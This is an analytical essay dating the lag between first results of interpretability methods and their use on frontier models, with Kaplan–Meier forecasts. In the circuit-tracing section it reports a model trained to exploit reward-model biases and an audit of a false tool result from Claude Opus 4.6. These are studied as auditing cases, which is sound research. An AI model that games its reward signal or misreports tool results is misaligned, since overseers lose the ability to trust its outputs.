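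In one test, the researchers told Claude to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, "nine" in later ones and "seven" later still, although Claude wrote only the sentence about the painting.

A more demanding experiment tested whether the directions that the lens finds change what a model says more effectively than other directions do. The researchers split the activation pattern for a concept into a part built from lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, but swapping it for another concept's lens part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size.

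The lens can show only concepts that have their own token, so it misses many names and phrases. Its readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the model. In a commentary on the paper, Neel Nanda adds that errors in the directions probably do more harm when researchers use the directions to change a model than when they only read it.

Nanda and two junior researchers tried to replicate the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They reproduced the results on multilingual text and on spotting typing errors. Swapping a concept had only a weak effect on what the model reported. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda attributes to either a mistake by the team or a less capable model. A quick attempt on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters seemed to work reasonably well, though the team did little checking.

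### Which of these methods had a toy stage

The table below lists each method's lag under the coding rule. Its last column shows whether there was ever a time when outsiders could have seen the method working only on small models.

| Method | First published results | First result on a frontier model | Research lag | Visible toy stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | October 2016 | October 2016 (loose) | about 0 | only within the first paper |
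| Steering vectors | May 2022 | May 2024 (loose), by September 2025 (strict) | 24 months, at most 40 months | yes |
| Activation oracles | October 2024 | December 2025 (loose) | 14 months | yes |
| Natural language autoencoders | May 2026 | May 2026 | 0 | no |
| Jacobian lens | July 2026 | July 2026 (loose) | 0 | disputed |

The 14-month delay for activation oracles comes from matching methods by input and output instead of by name. Karvonen and colleagues coined the name in December 2025, but they say others had already trained models to answer questions about activations. The earliest such paper they cite, by Costarelli and colleagues, dates from October 2024. Work before Karvonen and colleagues' paper was limited to narrow tasks, such as describing a model's beliefs about its user. They also describe PatchScopes, a 2024 method that skips the training, as an untrained oracle, and accepting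 that description would make the start date earlier. The end date is approximate because it is based on Claude Haiku 3.5, a lighter production model.

Natural language autoencoders probably had a toy stage that outsiders could not see. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, but a proposal without results does not count as the start of the delay. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention early experiments, and they trained versions for smaller models as well as for Opus 4.6. The recorded delay of zero is therefore weak evidence of how long the method took to scale. Chalnev independently developed a closely related design at about the same time, and if those results came out first, the start date should move back to the date of their release.

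The Jacobian lens is the hardest method to classify. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, takes the same activation and also returns a ranked list of words, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents the Jacobian lens as a refinement of it. On that view, only the calculation has changed, and the lag is about six years, counted from 2020. But the Jacobian lens estimates an activation's average effect on everything the model might say from that point on, which the logit lens does not. That difference favours treating it as a new method with its own start date and a lag of zero. A forecaster should run the calculation with both lags. The zero is approximate, because the main results are on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already about ten months old.

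Steering vectors and activation oracles are the closest precedents in this section for a method that works only on small models today, and they took between 14 and 40 months to reach large models. A method that needs only activations and labels can reach large models with no delay, as linear probes did.

The Jacobian lens also gives some reason to doubt that methods get harder to use as models grow. When the researchers asked Claude models of different sizes to hold a concept in mind, the lens tended to detect it more often in the larger ones, and Nanda's failures were on a comparatively small model. If the lens reads a kind of internal reasoning that small models barely do, testing it on toy models would have made it look less effective than it is.

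## Methods that took years

Probes, steering vectors and lenses work on activations at a chosen point in a model. Tracing how the model computes one activation from another is harder, and methods for it took longer to reach large models. Researchers published the first circuits from an image classifier in March 2020. Five years later, a team at Anthropic traced a wide range of behaviours in a commercial language model, but the tracing gave useful insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

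### Circuits found by hand

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied Inception v1, a 2014 network that classifies photographs. They worked out what a neuron responded to, then examined the weights connecting it to neurons in the previous layer. A neuron that responded to cars took its strongest inputs from neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights also depended on position, so windows near the top of an image patch counted towards a car, as did wheels near the bottom.

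Language models needed new mathematics because they contain attention heads, which copy information from one token to another. Elhage and colleagues developed it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021) by multiplying each head's weight matrices together in two pairs. One product shows which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the other shows how the information it copies affects the output. In a model with two attention layers and no neurons, the researchers found "induction heads", which continue a repeated pattern. If "Harry Potter" has already occurred in a text, these heads make "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry".

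Activation patching dates from the same period. In April 2020, Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias in GPT-2 models, which tend to continue "The nurse said that" with "she". They ran the models on the same sentence with "nurse" changed to "man", copied the activations of some components into a run on the original sentence, and measured how much more likely "he" became. Most of the effect came from a small part of the network.

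Wang and colleagues used patching to find a whole circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (November 2022). They studied GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". The researchers found 26 heads that produce this answer in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Others use this to stop later heads from attending to "John".
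3. The last group attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

When the researchers replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". They also switched off the heads that copy the name and found that backup heads took over, so a component can matter even if removing it changes little.

In July 2023, Lieberum and colleagues tried the approach on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Their paper, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, examined how the model picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. Patching still worked at this size, narrowing the search to a small set of heads and neuron layers. Explaining what those heads did was harder, and the team's account held for the usual answer labels but only partly when they replaced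 the labels with random letters.

Chinchilla was more than a year old by then, but it can count as a borderline frontier model because in mid-2022 it had scored just below Google's PaLM on MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark. If it is counted, activation patching has a loose research lag of 39 months.

Even in small models, the circuits explained less than they seemed to. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from late 2023, discusses a test in which researchers replace a component with their explanation of it. The score is 0 if the model does no better than when the component always gives its average output, and 100 per cent if the replacement doesn't make the model any worse. The dialogue puts the score for induction heads, explained as strictly repeating earlier patterns, at about 10 to 20 per cent. Its best example is a head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from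 repeating words when it shouldn't. A broad explanation of that head scored 77 per cent and a more specific one 30 to 40 per cent.

A high score can also be misleading. By a similar measure, GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's performance, since predicting text depends largely on basic grammar and common phrases. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score 90 per cent and leave out everything that makes it more capable than older models. For this reason, one participant wanted scores of about 99 per cent. Another replied that the differences relevant to safety may lie in a few crucial places, and that replacing a component disturbs the rest of the network even if the explanation is correct.

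### How sparse autoencoders reached large models

*Zoom In* also described an obstacle to circuit analysis. One neuron in Inception v1 responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so a single neuron helps represent unrelated concepts. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can trace circuits.

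Sparse autoencoders are meant to do this. For an activation x, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list f has one number for each feature in the dictionary, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. W, D, b and c are what the autoencoder learns. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the numbers in f)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with only a few features. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

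Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published the first results in December 2022. They generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, and found that a sparse autoencoder recovered those features. They also reported incomplete observations from a small language model. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* presented evidence that the method worked on a language model's own activations, and researchers soon trained bigger dictionaries.

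| Published | Model | Largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | One-layer language model with 512 neurons | 131,072 features |
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | about 34 million features |
| June 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million features |

The largest dictionary grew about 260-fold between October 2023 and May 2024. The loose research lag, from December 2022 to the May 2024 results on Claude 3 Sonnet, is 17 months. GPT-4 was 15 months old when OpenAI published its results. If it still ranked among the top five models then, the strict lag is 18 months.

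The October 2023 results in *Towards Monosemanticity* had raised hopes. Bricken and colleagues scored how well a person could interpret each neuron or feature, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

### Early arrival, disappointing results

The large dictionaries were less complete than their sizes suggest. About 65 per cent of the 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet never became active in a large test sample, leaving about 12 million in use.

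Other models besides GPT-4 also predicted text much worse when they ran on an autoencoder's reconstructions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a language model with one of the best autoencoders of the time inserted into it usually predicted text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires several autoencoders, which may degrade the model further. Bushnaq thought many people had missed the problem because papers reported the increase in loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing the loss takes far more compute when it is already low.

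In 2025, researchers compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on 113 datasets, using either autoencoder features or ordinary activations. They chose conditions in which the features might help, such as scarce or mislabeled data. The features did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on a few autoencoder features, especially for kinds of request missing from the training data. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders were also worse than simple methods at steering models.

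These results are not very surprising, because an autoencoder may drop information needed for a task, whereas a probe learns from examples of that task.

A readable feature is also only weak evidence that the method has found something real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to pictures of people.

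Auditors still use sparse autoencoders when they don't know what to look for. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as valuable for characterising safety-relevant behaviour, and mentions using them for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6. Their audit lag is therefore at most 38 months. The post also lists two practical problems: even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of them concern syntax or particular words.

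One proposed remedy averages the activations over a whole conversation turn before training the autoencoder. In a test on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a judge model chose the averaged features as the more complete description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. They were less accurate at telling one turn from nine others (74 per cent against 95 per cent) because averaging loses specific words.

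A forecast that sparse autoencoders would run on a frontier model within two years of December 2022 would have been right, but it would probably have been wrong to predict that they would beat linear probes at detecting harmful requests by then.

### What attribution graphs required

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point but doesn't show how a layer turns its input into its output. In June 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this with transcoders, which predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input using a few active features. This let them trace connections between features in small models such as GPT-2.

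Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the design so that a feature in one layer could contribute to the output of every later neuron layer as well as its own. The predicted output of layer 3, for example, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃ f₁ + D₂₃ f₂ + D₃₃ f₃

Here f₁ is the list of features at layer 1, and D₁₃ contains the weights from those features to the output of layer 3. With single-layer transcoders, a concept that affects many layers tends to need a new feature at each one. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the concept once, which makes the graph simpler.

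The researchers draw a graph for a single prompt in six steps:

1. Replace the model's neuron layers with the transcoder's features. The result is the replacement model.
2. At each layer, add an error term equal to the difference between the real output and the predicted one. Fix the attention patterns, which determine where each head gets its information, as they were in the original run. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
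3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature. This is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two. If "Dallas" has an activation of 2 and its weight to "Texas" is 0.5 (invented numbers), it adds 1.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little to the output.
5. Label the remaining features and group related ones by hand.
6. Suppress or strengthen those groups in the original model, and check whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts.

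The fourth step is necessary because even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so the team also had to build an interactive viewer.

Automatic pruning had begun earlier with ACDC, a tool that Conmy and colleagues published in April 2023. It tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. On one task in GPT-2 small, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Ameisen and colleagues could instead prune using the influences they had already calculated, without testing each connection in the model.

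The sixth step is needed because the replacement could produce the same outputs as the original through a different mechanism. The error terms also hide how much the transcoder misses. Without these terms, the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model reproduced the original's most likely next token on only 50 per cent of test prompts, though the team had left out the easiest prompts.

### How much the graphs explain

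The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. In one test, the question asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar question about Oakland, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model had a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

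In another case, closer to a safety audit, researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. One bias favoured telling people to call the emergency services whenever the law came up, and another favoured telling them to vote. After listing top law schools, the model told people to call the emergency services in 42 per cent of samples and to vote in 56 per cent. When the researchers suppressed the features related to reward-model biases, the rates fell to 6 per cent and zero.

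The bias features explained less of the same model's tendency to recommend chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", mostly through connections that bypassed the bias features. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

Lindsey and colleagues' rough impression is that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When they looked for signs that the model plans its rhymes in advance, they found features for the planned words in about half the poems. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graphs also leave out why attention heads move information from one token to another, even when that is the important step in a computation.

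Lindsey and colleagues caution against treating the method as ready for safety audits. A graph may reveal a problem by luck, but they saw a very significant likelihood that it would miss the computation that mattered, so finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model was safe. By February 2026, Anthropic's auditors were nevertheless using a graph to explain the false tool result in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit. They had already seen the behaviour and wanted to know its cause, which is easier than finding an unknown problem.

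### The approximation that scaled influence functions

The main obstacle for influence functions was the size of H, the matrix of second derivatives. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues approximated it one layer at a time, ignoring interactions between layers. Take a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. It has a million weights, so its part of H has a trillion entries. The researchers replaced that part with

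A ⊗ S

A is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix that describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and S does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of the large matrix is an entry of A multiplied by an entry of S. The two small matrices contain only two million numbers between them, and the inverse is also easy to compute:

(A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹

A further correction rescales the result to fit the data better. In tests on smaller networks, the approximation was about as accurate as earlier methods and far faster.

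Searching the training data also took a lot of compute, since each candidate text needs its own gradient. The team reduced the computation by first selecting texts that shared distinctive words with the prompt, and by processing many prompts together. Selecting texts by shared words could miss an influential text that used different ones.

The larger models also gave more interesting results. In the smaller ones, the most influential texts often shared words with the prompt, while in the model with 52 billion parameters they more often had a related theme.

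### The lags

| Method | First published results | First result on a frontier model | Research lag | Audit lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit analysis | March 2020 | July 2023 (loose), by February 2026 (strict) | 40 months, at most 71 months | at most 71 months |
| Activation patching | April 2020 | July 2023 (loose) | 39 months | not known |
| Sparse autoencoders | December 2022 | May 2024 (loose), June 2024 (strict, if GPT-4 counts) | 17 months, 18 months | at most 38 months |
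| Influence functions | March 2017 (start disputed) | not by August 2023 | over 117 months if still not reached | not known |

The 40-month figure for circuit analysis depends on the Chinchilla study, which covered one narrow task and produced a partial explanation. The study counts because the coding rule accepts incomplete applications. A funder who wanted to trace many kinds of behaviour would have waited 60 months, until March 2025, so 60 months is worth using as an alternative in any calculation.

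One could also treat attribution graphs as a new method that began in 2024 with Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoder circuits, which would make the lag to Claude 3.5 Haiku only nine months. But the older circuits were also maps of components and their effects on one another, which favours the earlier start date. Starting in 2024 would also leave out the years researchers spent getting a usable set of components.

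### Whether neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks that much of this work rested on a mistake. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons are understandable as they are, without a second network to separate their concepts.

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examined the neuron for cat faces and cars with better tools and concluded that it detects a V shape common to both. The Chinese technology site Leiphone reports in *推翻一切！* (2026) that fox faces and V-shaped jets of water also activate the neuron, while round objects push it in the opposite direction. The other main example in *Zoom In* was a car feature that appeared to spread across a group of dog neurons. Superposition would require later neurons to recover the car from that combination, but Cammarata found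 none that did.

Many neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were hard to interpret, but the essay attributes this to the network's design. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, with newer architectural features, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Leiphone also describes a direct test of superposition. Cammarata reduced one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If the theory is right, a network short of neurons should pack unrelated concepts together. Instead, each of the 10 neurons covered a broader but still coherent category, such as curves at many angles.

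The essay's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata assesses each neuron's positive and negative activations, or "poles", separately. About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

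Neurons that still seem to have several functions may have developed them from a single function. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's final form might think its triggers were unrelated.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Short written descriptions predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is an easy test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

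Work outside Goodfire supports part of the argument. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Changing a fact usually required altering many neurons, but most of them represented related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods. At detecting harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually trailed classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the weakness that hurt sparse autoencoders on detection tasks remains.

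### Objections to the essay

Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored, and on what counts as one job. Some of the closer checks used small samples. Cammarata advises treating the overall score as a rough guide, and included it partly because early readers wanted a number.

A more specific challenge came from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. This study took the 2.9 per cent rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed grew by a factor of about

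36 × 21.5 / 37.9 ≈ 20

or from roughly 14,000 to 286,000 per token. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models, though in one of them by only 40 per cent. Even if every neuron is easy to describe, a full account of one prediction may therefore get longer as models grow.

The same study questions how far Goodfire's 92.2 per cent figure generalises. Goodfire's test left untouched the one expert that processes every token. With that expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens before they reach an expert. The researchers have not yet tested for this effect in Goodfire's model, or tested the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

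Other critics doubt that readable neurons would solve the larger problem. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

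Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the list of numbers that the layers update for each token, where compression is more necessary. If so, methods that read this list, including many sparse autoencoders, would still need to separate concepts.

All the language-model results above come from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the labs knows whether these results hold for private models with undisclosed designs, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

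### How much of the delay was avoidable

If Cammarata is right, some of the delay in circuit analysis came from the belief that researchers had to separate a network's concepts before tracing its circuits. The first sparse autoencoder results appeared in December 2022 and the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, so researchers could have saved at most roughly 27 of the 60 months. Ameisen and colleagues note that the rest of their procedure can run on ordinary neurons and still give useful insight.

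The real saving was probably smaller. In 2023, Cammarata and others at OpenAI tried to automate the explanation of neurons by having GPT-4 describe those in GPT-2. The descriptions captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 per cent, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. A team that ignored superposition and studied neurons directly in 2023 would have had to work with those tools. Goodfire's newer descriptions come from AI agents that run experiments on each neuron, and agents that could do this were not available in 2023.

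## Turning a dozen lags into a probability

Nine of the methods dated so far have reached a frontier model, if borderline models count. Influence functions have not, nor have three newer methods still at toy scale. The table lists all thirteen cases, with waits counted to December 2026.

| Method | First published results | First result on a frontier model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | October 2016 | October 2016 | 0 |
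| Natural language autoencoders | May 2026 | May 2026 | 0 |
| Jacobian lens | July 2026 | July 2026 | 0 |
| Transcoders | June 2024 | March 2025 | 9 |
| Activation oracles | October 2024 | December 2025 | 14 |
| Sparse autoencoders | December 2022 | May 2024 | 17 |
| Steering vectors | May 2022 | May 2024 | 24 |
| Activation patching | April 2020 | July 2023 | 39 |
| Circuit analysis | March 2020 | July 2023 | 40 |
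| Toy-scale method A | about December 2025 | not yet | over 12 |
| Toy-scale method B | about January 2025 | not yet | over 23 |
| Toy-scale method C | about August 2023 | not yet | over 40 |
| Influence functions | March 2017 | not yet | over 117 |

Transcoders have their own row because, unlike sparse autoencoders, they do not reconstruct their own input. Attribution graphs stay under circuit analysis.

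These are loose lags, because too few methods have an exact strict lag to calculate with. A forecast based on the table is therefore a forecast that somebody will publish a first result, possibly a partial one, on a model at or just below the frontier.

### The range of past lags

Suppose that the next method is comparable to the nine that arrived, so that nobody could say in advance which of the ten would be quickest or slowest. Its lag is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. It has one chance in ten of being the shortest and one in ten of being the longest, which leaves eight in ten for falling between the two. For n past cases the formula is

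(n − 1) / (n + 1)

so there is an 80 per cent chance that the next lag falls between 0 and 40 months.

The formula assumes that no two lags are equal and that a new lag could be shorter than any on record, but here three lags are zero and none can be lower. *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (Loots and Coolen, 2026) sets out the underlying rule, which Hill proposed in 1968. The n past values divide the scale into n + 1 gaps, and the next value is equally likely to fall in each. The two gaps between the three zero lags shrink to a point, which puts two tenths of the probability on exactly zero. The gap below them adds another tenth, because the coding rule treats negative lags as zero. Only the gap above 40 months lies outside the range, so the coverage rises to 90 per cent.

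That is too optimistic because it ignores the four methods that have not arrived. Loots and Coolen also give bounds that hold however long the unfinished cases take. Thirteen cases make fourteen gaps. Nine lags are certainly 40 months or less, so at least nine gaps lie below 40 months. Methods A and B could still arrive within 40 months, which would raise the count to eleven, and the gap that contains the 40-month mark might also count. The chance of a lag of 40 months or less is therefore between 9/14 and 12/14, or 64 to 86 per cent.

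A range of lags from zero to more than three years is little use to a team planning 6 to 18 months ahead. To help that team, a forecaster needs probabilities for the months in between.

### Counting the methods that are still waiting

Cancer researchers have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They usually solve it with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain step by step. An unfinished case counts for as long as researchers have observed it, and then drops out of the calculation. If S is the share of methods that have not yet arrived, each month with an arrival changes it as follows:

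new S = old S × (1 − d / n)

Here d is the number of methods that arrive in that month and n is the number still waiting just before it.

| Month | Arrivals | Still waiting just before | S, all 13 methods | S, without the three zero lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 13 | 76.9% | 100% |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 69.2% | 90.0% |
| 14 | 1 | 8 | 60.6% | 78.8% |
| 17 | 1 | 7 | 51.9% | 67.5% |
| 24 | 1 | 5 | 41.5% | 54.0% |
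| 39 | 1 | 4 | 31.2% | 40.5% |
| 40 | 1 | 3 | 20.8% | 27.0% |

Before month 14, for example, four methods have arrived and method A has dropped out at 12 months, so eight remain. One of the eight arrives in month 14, so S falls from 69.2 to 69.2 × 7/8 = 60.6 per cent.

The median lag is the first month in which S is 50 per cent or less. For all thirteen methods it is 24 months. The median of the nine completed lags alone is 14 months, so leaving out the unfinished cases would lower the estimate by ten months.

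The last column repeats the calculation without methods that were already on a frontier model when first published, as recommended in the coding rule. After month 0, the calculation is the same except for its starting level. The median rises to 39 months, and the chance of arriving within 24 months of publication falls from 58 to 46 per cent. The lower figure is the right one for a new method that outsiders can see working only on small models, because its lag can no longer be zero.

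The ages of methods A, B and C are approximate, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate depends only on where they fall among the arrivals. Every figure in the table stays the same if A's age is anywhere from 9 to 13 months, B's from 17 to 23, and C's 40 or more.

### How exact the 46 per cent is

Some of the uncertainty comes from not knowing when the unfinished methods will arrive. To measure it, Loots and Coolen build on a rule in which an unfinished case shares its weight equally with the cases still waiting. The ten methods with a toy stage each start with a weight of 1/11, and the remaining 1/11 is reserved for the new method.

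1. Method A shares its 1/11 among itself and the eight methods still waiting at 12 months. Each of the eight now has 10/99.
2. Method B shares its 10/99 among itself and the five methods still waiting at 23 months. Each of the five now has about 11.8 per cent.
3. Four of those five are still waiting after month 24. Together they have 47 per cent, which is the lowest value for S.
4. The fifth is steering, which arrived in month 24. Its 11.8 per cent belongs to the gap between 24 and 39 months. Adding it gives the highest value for S, 59 per cent.

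The chance of arrival within 24 months is then between 41 and 53 per cent. Without the sharing rule, the range widens to between 4/11 and 7/11, or 36 to 64 per cent.

A larger uncertainty comes from having only ten cases. The usual standard error for a Kaplan–Meier estimate is

0.54 × √(1/(10 × 9) + 1/(8 × 7) + 1/(7 × 6) + 1/(5 × 4)) ≈ 0.17

The first number in each fraction is how many methods were waiting before an arrival, and the second is how many were waiting after it. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 per cent interval from about 12 to 80 per cent. The approximation is rough with so few cases, but the interval is too wide for a forecaster to defend 46 per cent over 35 or 55.

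### After a year of waiting

Most forecasts concern a method that has already been around for a while, and such a method has missed the short lags. Doctors make the same correction for patients who have already survived some years. In *Conditional recurrence-free survival after curative esophagectomy*, a study of cancer patients, the chance of surviving another y years after x years is

S(x + y) / S(x)

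For a method that is still at toy scale after 12 months, the chance of arriving in the next 24 is therefore

1 − S(36) / S(12) = 1 − 54.0 / 90.0 = 40 per cent

S(36) equals S(24) because no method arrived between those months. The column for all thirteen methods gives the same answer, 1 − 41.5/69.2, so including the zero lags in the reference class doesn't change the forecast for a method whose lag is already above zero. Counting method A in its own forecast also does no harm, because it drops out at 12 months and isn't used in the later steps.

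A method about which nothing is known thus has a 58 per cent chance of arriving within 24 months. The chance falls to 46 per cent if the method turns out to have a toy stage, and then to 40 per cent if another year passes without its arrival.

If a method has not arrived after 24 months, the estimated probability that it will arrive in the next 24 rises to 50 per cent. This is weak evidence that the chance of arrival increases with waiting, because the rise rests on two methods that arrived in months 39 and 40, both in the same paper. The estimate for the next 12 months alone is zero, which is not credible. It is zero because S changes only in months when a method arrived, and ten cases leave long gaps between those months.

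A cruder method avoids the gaps by assuming that a waiting method has the same chance of arriving in every month. The ten methods with a toy stage have waited 335 months between them, and six arrived, so the rate is 6/335, or about 1.8 per cent a month. Over 24 months this gives

1 − e^(−24 × 6/335) ≈ 35 per cent

at any age, and 19 per cent over 12 months. Influence functions supply more than a third of the 335 months. Without them the 24-month figure is 48 per cent.

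The constant rate is most useful for a method older than 40 months. Beyond that age, the Kaplan–Meier estimate depends only on influence functions, and because they have not arrived, it puts the chance of arrival at zero. Hill's rule better reflects the uncertainty of comparing with a single case. It treats the new method as equally likely to arrive before or after influence functions, so the chance of arrival in the next two years is between 0 and 50 per cent.

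Leaving out the unfinished cases would distort these probabilities more than it distorted the median. *Tricked by Truncation* (Van Den Bulte and Iyengar, 2011) showed that data without such cases create a false impression that the chance of the event rises with time. The six completed lags above zero illustrate this. Five of them are longer than 12 months, and three of those five end by month 36, which suggests that a method that has waited one year has a 60 per cent chance of working within the next two. Both of the lags longer than 24 months end by month 48, which suggests that a method that has waited two years is certain to work within the next two. With the unfinished cases included, the estimates are 40 and 50 per cent.

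### How far single dates move the result

Several dates in the table are disputable, so they are worth changing one at a time. The figures below are for methods with a toy stage.

| Change | Arrives within 24 months of publication | Arrives in the next 24 months after a year at toy scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 40% |
| Circuit analysis takes 60 months, up to the first broad set of circuits | 46% | 40% |
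| The Jacobian lens counts as a refinement of the logit lens, with a lag of 71 months | 41% | 35% |
| Transcoders do not count as a separate method | 40% | 40% |
| Steering takes 25 months instead of 24 | 32.5% | 40% |

The longest-running argument, about when circuit analysis arrived, makes no difference at this horizon. A one-month delay in steering's arrival also makes no difference after a year of waiting, when the window runs to month 36. It matters a great deal for a method just published, because steering's lag is exactly at the limit of the 24-month window. If Templeton and colleagues had published on Claude 3 Sonnet in June 2024 instead of May, the table would give a chance of one in three instead of nearly one in two. Reporting a whole curve, or at least the chances for 18, 24 and 40 months, shows this sensitivity to a one-month change better than a single figure does.

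### Methods that never arrive

By month 40, 27 per cent of the methods with a toy stage have not arrived. The Kaplan–Meier estimate cannot distinguish a method that will arrive late from one that never will, and it does not imply that S eventually reaches zero.

A worse problem is that failures are easy to forget. People remember sparse autoencoders partly because somebody ran them on a commercial model. A tool that one group tried on a small network in 2019 and then dropped is unlikely to be on anyone's list. Suppose that there were five such tools, each now unused for 60 months (an invented number). Adding them to the ten methods lowers the chance of arrival within 24 months to

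1 − (14/15 × 12/13 × 11/12 × 9/10) ≈ 29 per cent

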